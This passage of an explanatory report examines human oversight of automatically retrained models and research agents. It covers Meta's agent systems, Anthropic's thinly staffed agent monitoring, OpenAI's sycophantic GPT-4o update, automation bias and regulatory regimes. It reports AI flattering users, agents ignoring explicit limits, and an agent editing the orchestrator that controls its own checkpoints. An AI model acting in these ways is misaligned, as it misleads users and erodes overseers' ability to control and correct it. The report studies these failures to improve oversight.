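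Li and colleagues list four checkpoints in the design where Auto-RecSys can pause for a person's approval: choosing an idea, reviewing the code, submitting the training job and reviewing the results. They describe only the first two in their evaluation, where the system handles everything after the code review, including the analysis.

Their main claim about saving time is that a researcher's work on one idea falls from hours or days to minutes, but this is for the version with two checkpoints. A researcher who also examined the results would presumably need longer.

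In autonomous mode, the system skips the checkpoints and works through a ranked list of ideas. In the most autonomous session, an agent produced 970 consecutive log entries without human input. Li and colleagues recommend this mode only for low-risk ideas on a model with a mature playbook, because it may waste training on weak ideas.

A mature playbook is good evidence that the system can submit a training job correctly, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a worthwhile idea or interpret the results. A team could reasonably automate submission and keep the first and last checkpoints, where a researcher makes those two decisions.

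One episode shows why someone should examine the agent's results. After the baseline model changed, the agent retested ideas that had improved the old version, and six in a row failed. It concluded that the new baseline already captured the same information and moved on. That may be right, but the winner's curse could also explain some of the failures. Repeating the original tests on the old baseline would help distinguish the two explanations.

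Li and colleagues didn't measure whether autonomous mode produces better or worse models. A team could find out by running similar ideas in both modes and testing the resulting models on live users.

### Meta's agents for ranking ads

Meta also uses agents on the models that rank its ads, and keeps people more closely involved there. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that can work for weeks, shutting down while a training job runs and resuming when it ends. An engineer confirms the plan and the computing budget before the agent starts, and people give the final approval. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a companion system that writes the low-level code that runs such models on different chips.

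Three engineers using the Ranking Engineer Agent produced proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, or 16 in total. That is about five times as much output per engineer, measured in proposals rather than improvements that reached users.

Meta also claims that the agent doubled average accuracy across six models, but doesn't define accuracy. A model that was right 60% of the time couldn't double that, so the figure may refer to the size of the improvements. Gao and colleagues, who include many of the agent's developers, report more modest gains from a system with the same purpose. Their best configuration reduced prediction error on an experimental model by 2.56%, measured on stored data.

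Their system stops after every stage so that a reviewer can approve the idea, the planned experiments, the results and the final proposal. The reviewer can also change the work or end it at any of these points. The reviewers seem to have made a difference. Most candidates passed human review without rework for two of the five types of change the agent tried, and the results were mixed for the other three.

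### Engineering without research judgment

Agents at YouTube and Meta can measure each change against a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of language-model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

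The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one experiment using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents abandoned the promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again.

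YouTube uses live metrics to determine whether a change worked, so the agents need less of this judgment. Choosing those metrics is much more like the open-ended task in this test.

The agents also did not keep to explicit limits on the length of their papers, so any system with a safety limit only in its prompt may break that limit too. The risk may be smaller at YouTube, where the online agent runs once a day, than for an agent that works continuously for six days.

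Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They released reviews and logs so others can check their interpretation of the results.

Anthropic's figures seem to suggest faster progress. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously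 in any area the company measured.

The two findings are compatible. The index uses records such as Slack messages to measure who did the work, not whether the work was good. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues might have counted as leading their projects, even though experts rejected the results. The 26% is the company's own estimate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

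At this scale, people can review only some of what agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The engineers who assign the tasks may also check the results, but these figures don't show how carefully.

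### Agents that change their own tools

An agent can also change the software that controls it. Auto-RecSys uses background agents to monitor training jobs, but the agents kept stopping after three to five hours because each check added text to the language model's prompt until the prompt was too long for the model. An agent found the cause and designed a replacement that starts every check with a fresh prompt. It then submitted the code as a change to the orchestrator, the program that runs the whole system.

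This repair was useful, but a change to the orchestrator can affect every later experiment and could even alter when the system pauses for a person. Auto-RecSys publishes code changes as drafts in Meta's shared review system, so someone could have examined this one, though Li and colleagues don't say whether anyone did. A team could require human approval for orchestrator changes even in autonomous mode.

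The playbook has less protection, because the system accepts every update to it without a test. Li and colleagues argue that this is safe for dead ends, since those entries record failures that really happened. But an agent can record a real failure with the wrong cause. If a temporary fault makes two jobs fail on one type of chip, the agent might blame the chip in the playbook, and every later run might then avoid it. Li and colleagues suggest checking new entries for conflicts with proven methods, which would catch some of these errors.

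Amazon keeps a person in this part of the process. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks by following a written procedure with 44 decision steps. The agent used to write new code for these steps each time an alarm went off. Now a separate set of agents writes a small program for each step in advance and repairs it using past cases with known answers. The programs cut the typical response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, they reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one language model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another.

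A monitoring agent looks for unusual results from these programs. It once found that a data source had switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 had become 0.75. The tool-making agents can write a corrected program, but it goes into service only after it passes a test on separate cases and a person reviews it. Kujanpää and colleagues keep the manual review because they can't guarantee that automatic checks would catch every failure.

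People also had to clarify the procedure. Almost all the remaining errors came from four steps. For three of them, both the instructions and the training examples left out unusual cases. The fourth was ambiguous about the period over which to average a measurement, and the automatic repairs had fitted the program to the examples, departing from the written procedure. In tests with a stronger language model, adding the missing cases raised the share of attempts that produced a fully correct program from 94.5% to 96.6%. Clarifying the ambiguous instruction as well raised it to 99.9%.

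## Does human approval catch what automated tests miss?

If a company retrains 200 models every day and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each new version before approving it, the reviews take 50 hours a day. That would occupy six or seven people every day, including weekends. A single reviewer working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes per version, enough to glance at a test score and approve it.

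Under that load, approval becomes a formality unless the company stops reviewing every version. A reviewer with three hours a day could examine 12 versions picked at random, or only those that an automated test has flagged. Most versions would then go unreviewed, but the team would know which ones. Approving all 200 as a formality is worse, because the model registry then lists every version as approved, and colleagues may relax their own checks.

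Approval can also fail when reviewers have enough time. In April 2025, OpenAI's experts tested a single update by hand before its release. Some of them noticed that something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

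OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes, which staff test separately and then combine. This one included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users tend to favour answers that agree with them.

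OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer overtakes the honest one when the ratings' weight passes one third, even if the main signal's own scores stay the same.

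The combined model then went through the usual checks. It generally scored well on stored test questions, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious use. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while.

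Experts also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective comments justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

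People were involved at every stage, so this wasn't a failure of unattended automation. The testers noticed a problem but could not block the release, and the people who could block it trusted the metrics more. A bigger testing team would not have helped if the company could still overrule it whenever the scores were good.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' feeling deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they said it about every second update, it carried little information. But a veto could have been temporary, delaying the launch for a few days while someone asked the testers what felt wrong and wrote a test for it.

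OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The company had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that no launch is small, and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

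### What engineers say they check

OpenAI's mix of stored tests, live trials and hands-on checks resembles what engineers elsewhere describe. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for uses such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The engineers worked in a continual loop, evaluating models throughout a staged release and monitoring them afterwards.

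The interviews pointed to three things that determine whether a model succeeds in production: velocity, validation and versioning. These mean roughly how fast a team can try ideas, how well it checks them and how well it keeps track of old versions. Human approval could be part of validation, but it isn't one of the three. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), the title of a later paper from the same interviews, suggests one reason. If engineers don't expect to know how a model will behave until it is live, approving it beforehand can't settle much, and they would learn more from a small live trial.

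A newer study, *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about the engineering changes needed to turn a prototype into a product. Both groups are small, and interviews record what people say they do, so they can't show how many bad models a reviewer stopped.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure reviewers' mistakes directly. Participants typically judge a series of cases with advice from software that is sometimes wrong. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often participants follow bad advice or reject good advice.

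Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed this research. Many experiments found automation bias, a tendency to defer to software and check less for oneself. Experts show it too, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. If no test covers Portugal, for example, a reviewer might miss that a fraud model has started refusing nearly all payments from there. In a commission error, a person follows the software despite evidence against it, for instance by approving a model that passed its tests even though the chart on the screen shows refusals rising tenfold.

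The same thing happens outside the laboratory. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

Other people trust software too little. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Across the studies Green surveyed, an algorithm's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people who departed from it were usually wrong to do so.

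Even so, a poor reviewer can be worth having. Suppose four of the 200 daily versions are bad, and a reviewer stops half of the bad ones and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then blocks two bad versions and about ten good ones a day. Five out of six rejections are mistakes, but each mistake only leaves yesterday's model in service for another day. If a bad release does more harm than five such delays, the reviewer reduces the total harm, not counting the time spent on review.

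Green found little evidence that explaining the software's advice helps people review it. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people more of a model's workings reduced their ability to spot and correct its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and after instructions to verify the software's output.

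Accountability may work better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

None of these findings isolates the effect of time pressure, which a reviewer with 200 versions to approve would feel most. They mostly concern individual cases, such as one face or one defendant, while a person approving a model sees averages over thousands of cases and may have longer to think. Test scores are still a kind of automated recommendation, so some automation bias seems likely, but the error rates from these experiments can't be applied directly to model approval.

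### Green's critique and the replies

Green used this evidence to criticise 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require officials to keep discretion over the result, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these approaches require. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts the blame for its errors to front-line staff who had no say in its design.

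His strongest example is guidance that treats frequent overrides of the software as proof that a person is really deciding. If most overrides are mistakes, a rule that encourages them makes decisions worse, even though the records appear to show more human oversight.

Green wants to move the human decision earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

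Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the evidence as mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and ask what a person needs in order to succeed. They give four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it
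- self-control, including the ability to stay attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk

OpenAI's testers did not meet the first condition and only partly met the second. Someone who approves 200 nearly identical reports a day will struggle to meet the third, and an engineer whose bonus depends on release dates may not meet the fourth. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and seeks a remedy in institutional design.

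The four conditions help diagnose a failed review, but they don't answer Green's main objection. Epistemic access is the hard condition to meet, because most of a reviewer's task is recognising that a model is about to cause harm. The experiments suggest that people often fail to recognise this, and that explanations don't reliably help them.

The disagreement is narrower when the reviewer approves models. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. Green's critique therefore applies most directly to a fraud analyst who confirms individual refusals. Approving a training recipe before a company uses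 it is closer to what he recommends.

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. By that standard, a company can't treat approvals as evidence that its reviews work.

### More code, thinner review

The best recent evidence of what happens to reviewers when automated work piles up comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI tools within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product.

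| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and total volume to 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. In the table, the number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

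Despite this, the revert rate (the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests rejected or abandoned rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%.

The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing reviews were useless, because neither the merge rate nor the revert rate is a good measure of review. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that are accepted, so it can rise simply because checks are laxer. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. Neither rate captures security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to change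 later, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems.

The AI-written changes that people did review received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Reviewers seem to have spent more effort on some changes while approving many others without comment.

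This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. In 224 organisations' projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a human review, about the same share as in early 2024. But human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

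A reviewer of retrained models would probably reach the same limit sooner than a code reviewer, because two versions trained from the same recipe differ only in millions of numbers, with no changed lines of code to read.

### Approving the pipeline once

A company can review each training recipe instead of each model. If it spends four hours a quarter on each of its 200 pipelines, the reviews take 800 hours, compared with about 4,500 for reading every version. The reviewer can also examine the objective, the data sources and the pass marks of the automated tests.

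The GPT-4o case gives some support to this approach, because the fault came from a change in how OpenAI trained the model. A reviewer who saw the new reward signal could have asked whether any test would reveal flattery. But OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, so a reviewer has to consider the whole training recipe, including how the rewards combine.

An approved pipeline can still produce a bad model from bad data, and the systems around it can change, as the database permissions did at Cloudflare. Approval should therefore expire after a set time, or whenever a data source or an upstream system changes. No study described here compares this arrangement with approving every version, so the argument for it is based on workload and on how these failures arose.

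### Random audits

An auditor can pick a few items at random and examine them thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for AI research, to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question its developers in a meeting. The developers would have to explain the design and results without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until they could show that they understand it.

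The number of audits needed to find at least one failure follows from a short formula. If a share f of all items would fail and the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

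These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. If an auditor overlooks half of them, a 5% failure rate looks like 2.5%, and the auditor needs 91 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

Random audits can reveal a widespread problem but are unlikely to stop a particular bad model. If two of today's 200 versions are bad and a reviewer examines ten at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad version is about 10%. By the time the audits reveal a pattern, many bad versions will have gone out. But a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the automated tests miss something, which a reviewer who sees only flagged versions can't provide.

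Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules need refinement and that auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it.

### Escalation by risk

With escalation, software releases the routine versions and sends the doubtful ones to a person. If it picks out ten of the 200, a reviewer can spend 45 minutes on each within a working day.

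Some evidence for dividing the work this way comes from individual decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the proposed set. Choosing an answer is a different problem from testing a whole model.

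The difficulty is deciding which versions are doubtful. A rule based on test scores would have passed the GPT-4o update, which scored well, and so would a rule based on expected impact, since OpenAI thought the change was subtle. A rule that required a person to review any version with a new reward, data source or objective, however good its scores, could have caught it. Very few of 200 daily retrainings would need that review. Conflict between metrics and hands-on testing is another useful signal, and OpenAI now says it should be critical of the metrics in such cases.

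Anyone who can change the escalation rule can also stop versions from reaching human reviewers, much as researchers at Meta can switch off their agents' checkpoints. A team under pressure may raise the threshold until it has time to review every flagged version. Random audits of unflagged versions would show whether the team had set the threshold too high.

### A second model as the reviewer

A language model can read every test report and code change on the day it appears. The company in He and colleagues' study relied heavily on AI reviewers, and towards the end of the study it began to approve some changes automatically. The stable revert rate is mildly encouraging, but it is too limited a measure to show that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Faults that AI reviewers find may also go unrepaired, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to AI reviewers'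 criticism by adding caveats.

A second model may also miss the same errors as the first. If both learned from users' thumbs-up ratings, the second might score a flattering answer highly for the same reason the first wrote it. Bodkin and colleagues consider AI review useful but argue that nobody has shown it can adequately replace human understanding.

A company can measure whether human approval catches what automated tests miss. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to test oversight systems by directing an AI to sabotage the work they are meant to protect. A fraud team could run a simpler test by planting a few deliberately broken models in the review queue each month, with a lock that prevents their release. One might have been trained on yen recorded as dollars, and another might refuse most payments from one country. If the AI reviewer finds nine out of ten and the human reviewer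 finds four, the team can use that result to decide where to assign its people. It should keep inventing new faults, because either reviewer could learn to recognise the old ones.

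## What do regulators require before a model is changed?

Companies can usually decide which model updates a person reviews, but some regulators limit that choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits it for medical devices, the European Union for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and bank supervisors for the models banks use in important decisions. None of them requires a person to approve every retrained version.

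| Regime | Routine retraining | A larger change | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | No new submission if it follows a plan the FDA has reviewed | New submission to the FDA | Approval of a plan in advance |
| EU high-risk AI systems | No new assessment if the provider described it in the first one | New assessment, which the provider often carries out itself | A plan in advance, often without outside approval |
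| US banks | The bank decides what to check | The bank decides what to check | Mostly accountability afterwards |
| UK banks | Tests when small changes add up to a material one | Independent review and approval inside the bank | Internal approval of material changes, with a senior manager accountable for the whole system |

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again. Reapplying is manageable for a device that changes every few years, but not for software that its manufacturer wants to retrain every month.

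A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer ask in advance for permission to change a device. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) sets out how this works for devices that use AI. It follows a version from December 2024.

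An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan.

A plan has three parts, which Innolitics, a consultancy, gives in the FDA's own words from the December 2024 guidance. The examples below are invented, but they show what a plan for heart-scanning software might contain:

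- The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on scans from two more types of probe.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It might require that at least 90% of 400 new scans are good enough for a diagnosis.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks. Retraining might make the guidance worse for patients with obesity, so the manufacturer would test their scans separately.

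The FDA Group, another consultancy, says the protocol should also cover how the manufacturer will inform and train users and how it will monitor the device after an update. Much of this resembles the automated gates that other companies use, except that someone outside the manufacturer has read the criteria for passing before the first retraining.

In a 2024 draft for medical devices of all kinds, the FDA wanted a plan to include only a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. Based on The FDA Group's summary, it also appears that a plan can't cover fixes for safety problems or recalls, new groups of patients, or most changes that may need new clinical data. For example, if the FDA had authorised the heart software for adults, the manufacturer couldn't use its plan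 to extend the software to children.

The FDA doesn't rule out automatic updates. According to RegDesk, an earlier draft of the agency's guidance asked manufacturers to state whether software will implement each change on its own or whether a person has to review it or make a decision. The final guidance of December 2024 kept largely the same required parts, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025). A manufacturer that promises human review in its plan therefore can't quietly drop it later without departing from the plan the FDA reviewed.

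### What counts as a change under the EU AI Act

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) also lets a company plan its changes in advance, but often nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

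Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned change that does neither, such as fixing a spelling mistake on a results page, would not require a new assessment.

Some systems continue to learn after they go on sale. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

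Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring model and documents that it will retrain the model each month on new repayment records, keeping the same inputs and meeting a minimum accuracy. It can release each monthly version without another assessment. If it later adds applicants' social-media posts as an input, which the plan doesn't cover, it has to work out whether the change affects compliance, for instance by making the model less accurate for some groups of people.

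For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The FDA can refuse a vague plan before the device goes on sale, but a credit-scoring company judges its own plan, and an authority might examine it only after something has gone wrong. A phrase such as "regular retraining on relevant data" could cover almost any retraining, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how precisely providers describe their changes.

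Under Article 15 of the Act, providers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, a lender whose model wrongly refuses nearly everyone from one district gets few repayment records from there to correct the next version. The lender could collect more by approving a small random share of the applicants the model refuses, but would lose money on those who defaulted.

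Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a system while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, where appropriate, to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For example, a bank might let a loan officer overturn the system's refusal of a loan. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review a newly retrained model. It concentrates on the oversight of individual decisions, which experiments have found people often do poorly.

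These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Even then, they won't cover many of the systems described in earlier sections. The Act explicitly excludes financial fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and video recommendation isn't on the high-risk list either.

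### US banks after SR 11-7

US banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew at the same time, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

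The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices.

The regulators describe good practice, in which a bank generally validates a model before first using it. In an urgent case, the bank might use the model before validating it, but limit or closely monitor that use. How often it validates the model afterwards depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

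This leaves banks a lot of room to decide how to treat a model that retrains every night. If each version counted as a new model, staff would have to validate 365 a year. A bank could more plausibly validate the pipeline and its first model, monitor the results, and repeat the validation when something important changes. That interpretation fits the guidance, which ties the amount of checking to the risk, but the regulators don't specifically discuss automatic retraining.

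The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. OpenAI's testers had the expertise to notice something odd about the GPT-4o update, but they lacked the influence.

Banks also buy models from other companies. Suppose a bank buys fraud scores from a supplier that retrains its model every night and keeps the code secret. The bank can't inspect each version, but the Federal Reserve still considers it good practice to understand the supplier's model and compare its output with real outcomes. For card fraud, those outcomes include chargebacks, which can take weeks to arrive, so the bank may receive dozens of new versions before it can properly judge the first.

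The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Meta and YouTube use agents to redesign their models. If a bank used such an agent to rewrite a fraud model's training recipe, the guidance would cover the fraud model but not the agent. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG (2026).

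### UK rules for models that recalibrate themselves

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, deals directly with automatic changes in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements (the financial cushion they must hold against losses). They cover all models at those banks, including fraud models.

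The PRA expects banks to test material changes to a model, including those that occur "over a period of time" in models that adapt or recalibrate on their own. The bank has to compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

Those words about time matter because small changes add up. Suppose a bank counts a change as material if it alters the decision for more than 1% of loan applicants, and each nightly update alters 0.1%. Each update is far below the limit, but if they all affect different applicants, the total passes 1% on the 11th night and reaches 9% after 90 nights. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference model, as in the earlier test for slow declines, would reveal this.

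The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) originally had a separate clause for models that recalibrate dynamically. In *PS6/23*, it combined that clause with the one on model changes in general, so the same testing expectation now covers changes made by engineers and by software.

A material change also needs validation, independent review and approval inside the bank. The PRA expects validators to work independently of the model's developers and owners, and to make recommendations to a committee or person with the authority to approve the model. They review more important changes in more depth. They also revalidate models periodically, typically in less detail than the first time. A senior manager is accountable for the whole system of model controls.

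Each bank's own criteria for what is material determine how often a person gets involved. With a limit of 10% instead of 1%, the bank in the example could go more than three months without a review. The PRA also expects someone independent to verify that a bank's controls are adequate, so the bank should have to justify such a limit.

In WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, Karolos Korkas, who heads model risk for algorithmic trading at the bank Nomura, says that checking that these systems behave as expected puts a lot of pressure on his team because they run continuously. He says the team may have to move towards real-time monitoring. Software would then do more of the checking, and people would decide what it should measure.

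The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) amended SS1/23 in April 2026 but did not change these clauses. Its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) adds only that the expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal models.

### Does prior approval freeze models that should adapt?

Critics of prior approval argue that it keeps outdated models in service. If a regulator took 90 days to review every version and a company submitted them one at a time, the company could release only about four a year. Each would enter service with training data at least three months old. Most chargebacks take up to a month to arrive, so a fraud model's newest complete labels would be about four months old.

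A delay matters more when the task changes quickly. Four months is a long time in card fraud because fraudsters look for whatever the current model misses. Nobody is trying to evade heart ultrasound software, but its inputs still change when hospitals buy new probes or treat different patients.

The Bank of England met banks and insurers three times in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that caution in their risk departments may delay the use of AI. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Possible reasons for it included a shortage of people with AI skills and the wish to show supervisors that the firm had complied with every expectation, so looser rules would remove only part of the delay.

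Several participants also thought that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They questioned its focus on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on results. Regulated firms have an interest in lighter checks, but several participants, not necessarily the same ones, praised SS1/23 as a pragmatic way to let firms adopt AI. They would probably not have praised it if it had stopped them from changing their models.

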